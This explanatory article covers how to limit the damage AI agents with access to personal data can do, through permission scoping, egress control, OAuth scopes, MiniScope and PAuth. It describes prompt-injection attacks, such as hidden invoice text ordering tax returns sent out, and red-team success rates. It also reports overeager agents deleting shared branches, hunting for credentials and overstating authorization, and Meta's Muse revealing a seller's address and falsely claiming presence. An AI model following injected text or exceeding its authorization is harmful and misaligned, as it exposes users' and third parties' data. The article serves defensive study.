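# Limiting the Blast Radius of AI Agents That Have Access to Personal Data

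## What blast radius means for an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Given a request in ordinary language, it searches, reads, writes and sends until it has finished. Many agents now work inside people's own accounts, where they answer mail, open files and pay bills. An agent's blast radius is the data and accounts it could reach, and the effects it could cause, if it acted wrongly, before something outside the agent stopped it. Engineers took the term from explosives and had long used it to describe how far the damage from a server failure or a stolen password could spread.

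A user who notices something odd can cut off the agent's access, and a bank can freeze a payment, but both take time. The blast radius includes whatever the agent can do in the meantime.

An AI assistant for Nora, an imaginary self-employed translator, can read and send email from her account, which holds eleven years of messages. It can also read and change her calendar, open a folder that holds client contracts, tax returns and a scan of her passport, and make payments from her current account. The blast radius includes all of this and anything else that access lets the assistant reach. Most websites reset forgotten passwords by email, so an agent that can read Nora's inbox can also get into accounts she never connected to it.

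### How an agent acts, and why it confuses data with instructions

A language model only produces text, so an agent also needs a program that carries out actions for the model. The program sends the model a single document containing the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. A tool is an action the program can perform, such as searching mail or making a payment. When the model's reply names a tool and fills in the details in an agreed format, the program performs the action, adds the result to the document and sends it back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

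If Nora writes "pay the invoices that came in this week", the model's first reply might call the mail search, the next might open a message, and a later one might order a payment. In each round, the model picks an action and the program carries it out. A wrong choice by the model is the compromise, and the consequence follows when the program acts on it. Because the model and the program are separate pieces of software, developers can put a check between them.

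The weakness is that Nora's request and the text of a stranger's invoice arrive in the document as the same kind of thing. Training teaches models to give more weight to the user's words than to words in a web page or a message, but this is a learned tendency that no part of the program enforces. Software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models follow instructions in content, whoever wrote them. He coined the term prompt injection for instructions hidden in content an agent reads, which the agent then follows. The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Programs can guard against SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model receives both through one channel.

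### Hijacked agents and overeager agents

Suppose one of this week's invoices contains a line of white text on a white background, with instructions to forward three years of tax returns to a certain address and then delete the sent message. If Nora's assistant complies, it is a hijacked agent, one that follows an attacker's instructions instead of its user's.

Now suppose there is no attacker, and a payment fails because the current account is short. The assistant finds the login for Nora's savings in an old file, moves some money across and pays the invoice. Nora wanted the invoice paid, but she never agreed to that way of doing it. An agent that exceeds what its user authorized in this way is overeager.

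Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several similar real cases from the company's internal log of incidents with Claude Code, its agent for programmers. One user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of work in a code project. The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials that might work. Anthropic lists honest mistakes separately, such as mistaking a shared resource for a test copy, but they cause the same harm and also fit the definition of overeagerness given above.

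The two failures call for different defences. A hijacking involves hostile text, which a filter may spot, but the attacker can study the filter and try again. An overeager action involves no hostile text and looks like sensible problem-solving carried a step too far. Progress on one failure does not guarantee progress on the other. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of Anthropic's safety documentation for two 2026 models, notes better resistance to prompt injection. It also notes that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorized.

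### The chance of a failure and the size of it

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* splits the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Multiplying the two gives the expected harm. The company reports that better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the potential damage only grows as agents gain abilities and access. Its engineers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which they would have refused to do twelve months earlier.

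One can reduce either factor, but limiting the damage sets a maximum loss before deployment, without any need to estimate how often hijackings happen. Suppose Nora's bank lets her restrict the assistant to twelve named payees and a total of €300 a day. A hijacked assistant could then lose her at most €300 a day, and the money would go to people she already pays. The bank's software applies the rule without reading the invoices, so nothing written in an invoice can change it. Writing "never pay more than €300" in the assistant's instructions would not guarantee the same limit, because the model processes that sentence as text along with the invoices and may not follow it.

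The €300 is part of the residual blast radius, the harm that is still possible when every control works as designed.

When AI agents were still new, Willison (2023), in *Recommendations to help mitigate prompt injection*, advised developers to assume that an attacker who can get text into a system can trigger any action available to the model, and to limit in advance the damage a successful attack could do.

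### Four controls

Capability scoping limits which actions an agent can take, and on which resources. Examples include the bank's rule and letting the assistant draft mail but not send it. The idea comes from the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every program should run with only the rights its job requires. The principle is harder to apply to an agent because the agent's job changes with every request.

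Data compartmentalization means separating data so that one task or component cannot read or pass on another's. Paying this week's invoices requires this week's mail but not tax returns, so the assistant could do it in a session without access to the tax folder. If the assistant keeps notes between sessions, they can undo this separation, because an instruction planted in them on Monday is still there when it opens the tax folder on Friday.

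Egress control limits where and how data can leave the agent's environment. Often the agent runs in a sandbox, which restricts the files and network addresses a program can use, and the sandbox applies an allowlist, which blocks all destinations except those listed. In 1973, Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, which is how to stop a program from leaking the data it works on, including through channels not meant for communication. Data can also leak through permitted channels, as Anthropic learned when files left its office agent, Claude Cowork, through an address on the allowlist.

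Credential minimization means giving the agent as few keys and tokens as possible, each narrow and short-lived, or having the surrounding software keep them where the agent cannot reach them. A token lets whoever presents it use a service on someone's behalf. In 1988 Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system's billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, because it used its own authority to serve someone who lacked that authority. A hijacked assistant with Nora's tokens could likewise use her access to serve an attacker.

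### The lethal trifecta

According to Willison, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. He calls this combination the lethal trifecta. When all three are present, an attacker can plant an instruction telling the agent to fetch the data and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this attack.

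Nora's mail account alone is enough to create this combination, because the inbox is private, any stranger can write to it, and the assistant can send mail. Even an assistant that could not send mail might still leak data through web addresses. A request to load an image can carry stolen text inside the image's address, and so can a link that the user clicks.

The test only addresses data leaks, so an agent that passes it can still do harm. A hijacked assistant can pay a false invoice without leaking anything, and an overeager one can delete a folder without reading untrusted content or having any way to send data out. Capability scoping and credential minimization are the main defenses against these failures.

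### Robust models or hard limits

People who build and attack agents disagree about where to focus their effort. Some want to make the model so resistant, and the automatic checks around it so good, that failures become too rare to worry about. Others think any miss rate above zero calls for a hard limit.

The first side has considerable evidence. In late 2025 the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and that the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 4.7 in Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark succeeded roughly 0.1% of the time on one attempt and 5–6% after a hundred adaptive attempts, in which the attacker adjusts the attack along the way.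 For Opus 5, released that summer, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios and a 2.0% success rate after fifteen attempts on another Gray Swan test. These tests differ, so their results are not directly comparable, but it is fairly clear that success rates are falling.

Attack success rates depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but in a graphical interface attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 9.5% for *p* = 0.1% and *n* = 100. The measured 5–6% is lower, which suggests that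 attacks on some tasks fail however often the attacker tries. But an attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. At a 0.1% success rate, sending one message to each of a million people's assistants would hijack about a thousand of them.

Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each risky command, and users approved about 93% of the requests, many of them presumably without reading. Auto mode instead uses a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each proposed action. According to Anthropic, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read, so neither can persuade it to allow an action. A separate probe scans incoming content and attaches a warning when something looks like a prompt injection.

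In Anthropic's first tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of real overeager actions. The 17% figure is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated an earlier approval or a loosely worded request as consent to something the user had never agreed to.

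Anthropic nonetheless made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, 2026, and in late October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own at stake. People guarding their own files might do better, but they seem very unlikely to close so wide a gap. To test prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in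 auto mode.

Ten runs of one attack are hardly independent, so the sample is closer to 72 scenarios than to the total number of runs, and zero successes in 72 is still compatible with a true success rate of about 4% for scenarios of that kind. More importantly, the testers had tuned their attacks against the older Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence about attacks developed against auto mode itself. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode less than two weeks after the new default took effect. The attack worked in three or four runs out of five, a very small sample.

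Other tests support this. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of attacks on agents doing office work, reports success rates of 2.4% against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2. PromptArmor is a security vendor and set out to build attacks that work on the newest models, so its figures lean towards the worst case, but that is the case attackers look for. For overeager actions, BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes a stress test built from 128 maintenance requests of varying vagueness. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that the testers thought it should block. The figure is rough because the agent ran on an older model, Sonnet 4.6, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. Still, it shows how far the 17% figure can rise when users are unclear about what they want.

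Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" all day, but remains unpersuaded that it protects against prompt injection. Willison's 2025 essay gives the reason when it says that catching 95% of attacks, as some products claim to do, is a failing grade in web security. Attackers, unlike accidents, search for the gap in a filter, and once one of them finds it, the filter's success rate against other attacks no longer describes the danger.

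Some attacks also contain nothing that a filter would detect. Anthropic reports that in a February 2026 exercise, one of its researchers sent an employee a friendly message with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, whom the model's defences treat as a legitimate source of instructions. Only blocking the outgoing transfer or keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach would have helped.

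Hard limits have drawbacks. Each new ability needs fresh configuration, and an assistant that can't send anything can't answer Nora's clients. People also set limits in the wrong place. But the argument for hard limits does not depend on models being weak. Even Anthropic, which is confident in auto mode, advises containing the agent's environment before steering the model. People still disagree about whether a low enough failure rate can ever justify leaving the whole trifecta in place. For overeager agents, a check that stops most bad actions reduces the expected harm roughly in proportion, which may well be enough where the damage is easy to undo. The published failure rates are too high for Nora's inbox, because an attacker who succeeds there once can use password resets to get into her other accounts.

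## Meta's Muse: an assistant that gave out its user's home address

Meta launched a personal AI agent called Muse on September 8, 2026. Muse works across its user's apps, and Meta promised that it can "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf" (Winnipeg Free Press, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). Later that month Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse run his Facebook Marketplace listings as an experiment.

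One of the listings was a keyboard. Robb had entered his home address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, as Arntz reports in *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home* (2026). A buyer made a low offer, and Muse accepted it. When the buyer asked where to come, Muse sent the address and arranged a pickup.

*Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says* (Constantin, 2026) gives a timeline based on Muse's own account of the evening. The buyer reached Robb's building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse replied "Yep I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb was out. The buyer gave up at 9:38 and left Robb a negative rating. Muse then apologized to the buyer, again from Robb's account, and offered another day. Robb learned of this late that night and told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without checking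 with him.

The damage was small. Robb lost a sale and got a bad rating, but he lives in a building with security, and he and the buyer later made amends. Still, nobody can take back an address once a stranger has it, and Robb said the evening could have gone far worse for someone more vulnerable.

### What "always allow" allowed

David Singleton of the Muse team said that in similar reports Meta had always found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already there. According to a later explanation in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions that Robb granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which held the pickup address. This is consistent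 with both statements, because a user who chooses "always allow" answers once and the software applies that answer to every later action of the same kind.

Robb thought he was letting Muse deal with buyers, and that it would check with him before giving out his address or accepting an offer. Judging by what happened, he had allowed it to tell any buyer anything in the profile and to close a deal without asking him again. The same permission covered confirming that an item was still available and disclosing where he lived.

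Muse therefore exceeded what Robb believed he had authorized but stayed within the permission he had given, and whether it was overeager depends on which of these counts as the authorization. For measuring blast radius, the permission he had given matters more. The permission system apparently worked as designed and Muse still gave out the address, so the address was part of the residual blast radius from the day Robb clicked the button.

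On another of Robb's listings, Muse failed to keep to a limit he had set. It suggested to a buyer that he would take $100 less than his stated minimum. Meta acknowledged this as an error.

Muse did let users limit its permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta's executives said that people who have to approve every small action start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about sensitive actions and goes ahead with lower-risk ones that the user has already authorized. This is sensible, but somebody has to decide which actions are sensitive, and a reply to a buyer is no longer low-risk if it contains a home address.

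### A columnist's messages and Apple's response

A second dispute concerned what Muse could read. Jason Aten, a columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Muse had monitored the notifications on his Mac, including those from Apple's Messages app, without his permission. Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone answered that the integration is "entirely opt-in", because a user has to turn on both a Mac setting called Full Disk Access and a Messages connector in Muse. Aten said he had granted neither. Both accounts could be true if Muse picked up the notifications some other way, such as by reading the screen, but that is a guess. If Meta is right, a professional technology writer lost track of what he had switched on, and other users may well do the same.

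macOS, the Mac's operating system, normally keeps apps out of certain private data. Full Disk Access lifts most of these protections for one app. It exists because a backup program has to copy everything. On October 2, 2026 Apple warned that some developers were using it in ways that could expose a user's files, emails, messages and browsing history without the user fully understanding this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful*, notes that Apple promised new controls but gave neither a date nor details. Apple named no agent, though it cited the growing autonomy of AI agents as the reason.

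The details came in mid-November with the second test version of macOS 27.3, and *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3* (Tsai, 2026) describes the new steps. When a user adds an app, the default button is now "Choose Folders", which limits the app to the folders the user picks. To grant full access, the user must click "Bypass System Protections", then a separate red button for each type of data, then another button to turn the access on, and then enter a password and confirm. A warning sign then stays next to the app in the settings.

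Apple also split up a second permission, a single switch that had let an app send email, record the screen and control any other app. Users can now choose which apps an automation tool may control. Hackett's *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (2026) gives the example of a tool that can control Mail but not Messages.

The operating system enforces these limits whatever the agent decides to do. But permissions that users granted before the change remain, so an agent that already has access to the whole disk keeps it. An app also cannot specify to macOS which folders it needs, so the user has to work that out, and Apple advises anyone unsure to contact the app's developer. Tsai, who develops Mac software, also wants a read-only option, which would let an app use data without being able to damage it. Read-only access would not prevent leaks, and Tsai worries less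 about those only because a separate program blocks most apps on Tsai's Mac from the network.

None of this would have helped Robb. His address was in a Facebook profile, which macOS does not control.

### Consent as a limit

Meta's standing permission and Apple's row of red buttons both rely on the user to refuse dangerous actions. Evidence from Claude Code is discouraging. Its users approved about 93% of permission requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them, a pattern that appeared within weeks of launch. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may well have been fine.

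Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. They have moved their supervision from before the action to during it. This can work for a programmer who is watching the screen and can undo a bad edit. It could not have worked for Robb, who was out and could not have taken the address back by interrupting the assistant.

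Asking for permission less often should make each request count for more. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by running it in a sandbox, which limits what its actions can reach, so fewer of them need approval. An "always allow" button also removes prompts, but it doesn't limit what the agent can reach, and the user has to decide when they know least. Robb answered before any buyer had written to him. If Muse had asked him that evening whether to send his home address to a particular stranger, he could have refused that specific request.

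### When nobody attacks the agent

If users do not reliably refuse, perhaps the agent can recognize the limits of its own authority. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*. They turned 44 documented cases of agents overstepping into tasks, each with the user's instruction, the criteria for finishing the job, and the specific actions that the instruction does not cover. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account, even if it then fixes the error. The researchers made another 242 tasks by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent, for 286 in all.

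The test environment did not block the unauthorized action, but every task could be completed without it. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent avoids the action when no capability limits prevent it. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) ran every task at two levels of reasoning effort in three agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs.

Agents overstepped in 19.2% of the runs. The rate was lowest for GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's agent program (10.5%) and highest for GLM 5.3 at high effort in the same program (26.6%). Extra reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped 17.9% of the time when doing so caused direct harm and 20.8% when it did not, a gap that could be due to chance.

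Zhang and colleagues take the overall rate of 19.2% to mean that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one of them. This seems too strong, because they built the tasks around known failures and then put the agent under pressure. The rate on ordinary errands is probably lower. However, the benchmark counts only the actions listed in advance for each task, so an agent that overstepped in some other way would have passed.

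The comparison closest to Robb's case uses 87 pairs of tasks, with a malicious injection in one task of each pair and ordinary pressure in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with an injection and 23.5% of runs with ordinary pressure. Developers have worked hard to make agents resist injections, which may explain the difference. A buyer asking where to collect a keyboard is ordinary pressure, and the question contains nothing for an injection filter to detect.

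Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they asked the user something before finishing, and in 21.6% of the other runs. This is a correlation, and more careful agents may simply ask more. Some agents that asked still overstepped, even though the simulated user was a better supervisor than a real one. It refused every unauthorized action that an agent proposed, and it never got tired.

### Other people's data

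Robb chose to use Muse, but an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, who may never have agreed to it. Veronica Rivera, who studies security and privacy at Georgia Tech, makes this point in Grantham-Philips's article. An agent's blast radius includes all the data it can reach, whoever it concerns. Nora's eleven years of mail might include a client's unpublished contract, a friend's account of a divorce and her sister's test results. These people never saw a permission screen and can't withdraw the agent's access.

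Even Nora can withdraw it only in part, because disconnecting the agent protects future messages but not old ones. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto says that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, and that there is no taking back what it has seen.

Krištopaitytė notes in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (2026) that Meta's 3.9 billion users could all feed Muse's memory of their friends, family and contacts. Meta says that Muse learns about the people around a user from public information and from what the user has chosen to share, and that this information stays secure for each user. Several US states are investigating reports that Muse profiled users and showed them other people's bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). If the reports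 about bank balances are true, data compartmentalization between users failed, and no permission setting would have protected the people whose balances appeared.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose at hand. This duty, called data minimization, binds a company even when the user has clicked "allow", and it also applies to the company's default settings. Canada's federal privacy law similarly limits collection to what a stated purpose requires. The GDPR exempts people who handle data for purely private reasons, so someone who lets an agent read family mail does not break it, but the company that provides the agent is not exempt. Nora, who handles clients' data for her business, has duties of her own.

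How much the duty requires depends on how one describes the purpose. Almost any message is arguably necessary for "a personal assistant that knows your life". To sell a keyboard, the agent needs only a description, a lowest price and some free evenings, and nobody needs the address until a buyer has agreed to come. The narrower purpose fits the GDPR better, because the regulation also requires purposes to be specific, but a company whose product improves with every message it reads has an interest in the broader one.

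### A permission that would have kept the address private

Arntz suggests that people who only want help writing replies leave automatic sending off. With it off, Robb would have seen his address in a draft before it went out. But he would also have had to approve every message, which is most of the work he wanted to hand over, and after enough harmless drafts he might have stopped reading them.

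Marketplace already had a more limited tool, AI replies to buyers' questions, which Meta (2026) announced in March 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Writes Listings and Sets Prices for Facebook Marketplace Sellers* explains that the seller can preview and edit the reply, which then goes out when a buyer asks whether the item is still available. After checking the text once, the seller knows what buyers will receive, but this kind of reply cannot be used to haggle.

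To keep Muse haggling for him, Robb needed a permission that let it answer questions and negotiate freely without seeing his address. Once Muse had a deal, Marketplace's own software would show Robb the buyer's name, the price and the time, and would send the address only if he approved. Telling Muse to keep the address secret would be weaker protection, since it had already failed to stick to a minimum price.

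With this approach, Robb would have to make one decision per sale. If ten buyers write about an item and each conversation takes eight replies, approving every draft means eighty decisions. Sales would also be somewhat slower. The keyboard buyer might have waited an hour for an answer that evening, or bought a different keyboard. But Robb would have known someone was coming and could have said he was out.

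Arntz also suggests giving a public place as the pickup location, which gives the seller part of this protection without new software. The seller then has to walk there, and Muse could still send a buyer to meet the seller without the seller knowing.

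## Microsoft Graph: finding the smallest permission for a task

Robb gave Muse a far broader permission than selling a keyboard required. The standard advice is to grant the least privilege that will do the job, which assumes that someone can tell which of two permissions is smaller. Microsoft Graph, the interface programs use to reach mail, files and calendars in Microsoft 365, can be used to test this assumption. It has hundreds of permissions, so one might expect a close fit for every task.

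### How OAuth delegates access

Programs that needed access to a person's mail used to require the password. Most large services now use the OAuth standard, which avoids this. When Nora connects an agent to her Outlook account, her browser opens Microsoft's login page. She signs in, sees which permissions the agent's developer has requested, and accepts or refuses. If she accepts, Microsoft issues a token that carries those permissions, called scopes. The agent attaches the token to each request, and Microsoft's server rejects any request outside the scopes. The agent never receives her password, but a thief could still use a stolen token.

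Microsoft builds the names of its scopes from a resource, an operation and sometimes a constraint. User.Read lets a program read the signed-in user's profile, and User.Read.All extends this to everyone in the organization's directory. Files.Read covers Nora's own files. Microsoft says Files.Read.All covers every file the user can access, which would include those that clients have shared with her. Programs can also hold "application" permissions, which an administrator approves in advance and which work with no user signed in.

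Developers often request more access than their programs need. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026) found that excessive access was common among third-party apps for Microsoft 365. Judging whether a request is excessive requires a way to compare permissions.

### When two permissions are both the smallest

*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (Xu, 2026) compares permissions using Microsoft's and Google's published tables of what each permission authorizes. Microsoft's table has 22,305 entries linking 919 permissions to Graph's endpoints, the addresses to which programs send particular requests.

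Xu treats each permission *s* as the set of operations it allows, *M*(*s*). Permission *s* is no larger than permission *t* if *t* allows every operation that *s* allows, or *M*(*s*) ⊆ *M*(*t*). A grant is one or more permissions held together. It is sufficient if it allows every operation in the task, and minimal if no sufficient grant allows a proper subset of its operations.

A task can have more than one smallest sufficient permission. Suppose Nora's agent only has to read her calendar, and a service offers one permission for reading calendars and contacts and another for reading and changing calendars. Either is enough for the task, but the first also exposes her contacts and the second also lets the agent change her appointments. Neither permission includes the other, so the rule "grant the least privilege" doesn't determine which one she should choose.

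To estimate how often a task has more than one minimal grant, Xu made tasks by grouping endpoints whose addresses begin the same way. Of 493 tasks that an agent would do for a signed-in user at work, 29.8% had two or more minimal grants. The share was 30.7% for 450 tasks done under application permissions and 3.2% on Google's services, which Xu links to Google's finer-grained scopes. Because the tasks come from the structure of the catalogues, these figures don't measure how often working agents meet the problem. Still, the gap between Microsoft and Google suggests that much of the problem depends on how a catalogue is designed.

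Microsoft also gives almost every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels usually can't break a tie between competing grants. Both grants have the same level in 67.4% of the competing pairs for signed-in users and 74.4% of those for application permissions. For example, to list and create records of what users have allowed programs to do, a program can hold either Directory.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 355 endpoints, or DelegatedPermissionGrant.ReadWrite.All, which reaches 11. Both are level 4, which is defensible because either permission lets a program give other programs access to people's data, but the shared level hides the difference in reach. Even when one grant strictly contains the other, they have the same level about 61% of the time.

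Most administrators would take the permission with 11 endpoints, even though neither contains the other. To help separate such easy cases from hard ones, Xu's other measures count the endpoints a grant reaches, the endpoints that change something, and the service areas it touches, and record whether it reaches administrative functions. At least two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders in 23.4% of pairs for signed-in users and 15.7% for application permissions, or 30.7% and 23.7% if each distinct pair counts only once. In nearly all the remaining pairs, one grant was at least as small on every measure and smaller on at least one. The measures therefore settle most of the ties, but where they conflict, someone has to decide which harm matters more.

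### Whose data each choice exposes

Suppose a translation agency has given Nora a guest account in its Microsoft directory. The agency's IT administrator wants an agent to manage application registrations, the records that let programs such as payroll software sign in. Xu found two minimal grants for this job.

| Grant | Endpoints reached | Endpoints that change something | Main exposure if someone hijacks the agent |
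|---|---|---|---|
| Application.ReadWrite.All | 243 | 153 | The agency's programs, and the data those programs can read |
| AppRegistration.Create with Directory.Read.All | 297 | 20 | Names and group memberships of staff and guests |

Microsoft says that Application.ReadWrite.All allows an app to manage every application in the organization. A hijacked agent with this permission could disable the payroll software. Less visibly, it could edit another program's registration, which usually lets it add a password and sign in as that program. If the agency's invoicing program holds Nora's bank details, the blast radius includes them.

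Directory.Read.All covers the lists of users, groups and group members, according to Lightning Tools' *Microsoft Graph API Permissions*. With the second grant, a hijacked agent could leak the names of everyone who works for the agency, including Nora, but it could change far less. Nora would probably prefer this. A women's refuge might choose the other grant, because the list of names may be what it most needs to protect.

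Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant. Leaving the choice to the agent works less well. When Xu offered six models both minimal and larger grants, they picked a minimal one in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But in 22.1% of decisions, they picked a grant when another option was at least as good on all four measures and better on at least one. Microsoft could also remove many of the ties by adding permissions that cover only what the competing grants have in common.

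### MiniScope: computing a minimal set

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng et al., 2025) describes a system that determines the permissions for each task and enforces them outside the model. The system uses a service's documentation to determine which scopes authorize which operations, then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, with broader ones above those they contain. Scope names do not reliably show which scopes contain others. In Outlook, for example, Mail.ReadWrite does not contain Mail.Read, although its name suggests that it does.

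The agent submits a plan listing the operations it intends to perform. MiniScope then chooses permissions that cover every operation in the plan while minimizing Σ cost(*v*)·*x*ᵥ, where *x*ᵥ is 1 if the agent gets permission *v* and 0 if it doesn't. By default, cost(*v*) is the number of operations *v* allows. If the plan needs a permission the agent lacks, MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse it, or allow it once, for the session, or always. A separate checker holds the user's real credentials and blocks any call outside the granted permissions.

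The researchers tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Outlook and Slack. It made tasks take 1–6% longer. When leading commercial language models chose the permissions instead, they picked the minimal set only 70–83% of the time and often allowed too much. The researchers also used MiniScope to find excessive permission requests in real products. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector advertised read-only features that needed 32 operations, but it requested permissions for 50, including some that could change or delete mail.

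MiniScope always returns an answer, even when Xu's analysis finds a tie. For the agency's application registrations, its default cost would favour Application.ReadWrite.All, which allows 153 ways to change something, because 243 is less than 297. A developer can substitute another cost, but whoever sets it is then choosing between the permissions on the agency's behalf.

The other drawback is interruptions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, between 18% and 60% of requests needed the user's confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always clicked "Always allow" soon stopped seeing confirmation prompts, but by then the agent held every permission it had ever needed.

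### "Send mail" does not specify a recipient

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope does not stop an attack that stays within a granted scope. If Nora lets her agent send mail so it can invoice a client, the same permission lets it send her tax returns to a stranger. Microsoft's constraints can limit some permissions to selected resources or to applications the program itself created, but none of them limits who receives a message. Enforced scopes may still prevent much of the harm a hijacked agent could do, depending on what the remaining scopes allow.

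Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that finer scopes cannot solve this. A bank could offer a permission for transfers up to $500, but an agent told to pay $100 could still pay $499, or pay the wrong person. Separate permissions for every combination of recipient, amount and date would be endless. Some values, such as "a quarter of my credit card balance", also don't exist yet when the user gives consent.

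The PAuth system treats the task as the authorization. Suppose a user asks an agent to check a Citi credit card and, if the balance is over $1,000, to pay a quarter of it from a Chase account. The user signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it. Each bank's own language model translates the text into simple code. Ordinary software then extracts a "slice" from that code, which is the exact call the bank should expect. Chase's slice allows a payment to Citi of a quarter of the balance, if the balance is over $1,000.

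The agent then asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in an "envelope", a record of the value and its source, signed by Citi so that the agent cannot forge it. When the agent orders a $300 payment, it passes the envelope to Chase, which verifies Citi's signature, checks the condition and does the division. If a hijacked agent orders $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user before paying.

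Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 adversarial calls, which changed amounts or recipients, used tools the task didn't require, or skipped conditions. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and let all 100 tasks run without further questions, but the researchers had first rewritten the vaguer tasks. For example, they changed "Add her to the necessary channels" to a request that named the channels. With the original wording, 71 of the 100 tasks ran without a question.

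PAuth could cover only part of Nora's work. When a value depends on a language model's judgement, PAuth inserts a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the agent always has to ask before making the call. Nora could let her agent pay bills freely, but she would be back to approving each reply to a client's email, because the model decides what the reply says.

The translation costs between $0.002 and $0.038 per task for each connected service, so at most about 19 cents for five services. The loss of privacy may matter more. PAuth narrows what the agent can do, but it weakens the separation between the services, because the working version sends the full text of the task to every connected service. If Nora asks her agent to pay a clinic for a blood test and send her sister the receipt, her bank and her mail provider both learn about the test.

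PAuth also depends on the user reading each task carefully and the services' models translating it correctly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, objects that a slice can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may request a broader slice than the user intended. The 634 calls do not test either problem, because the researchers issued them against correct slices.

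### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

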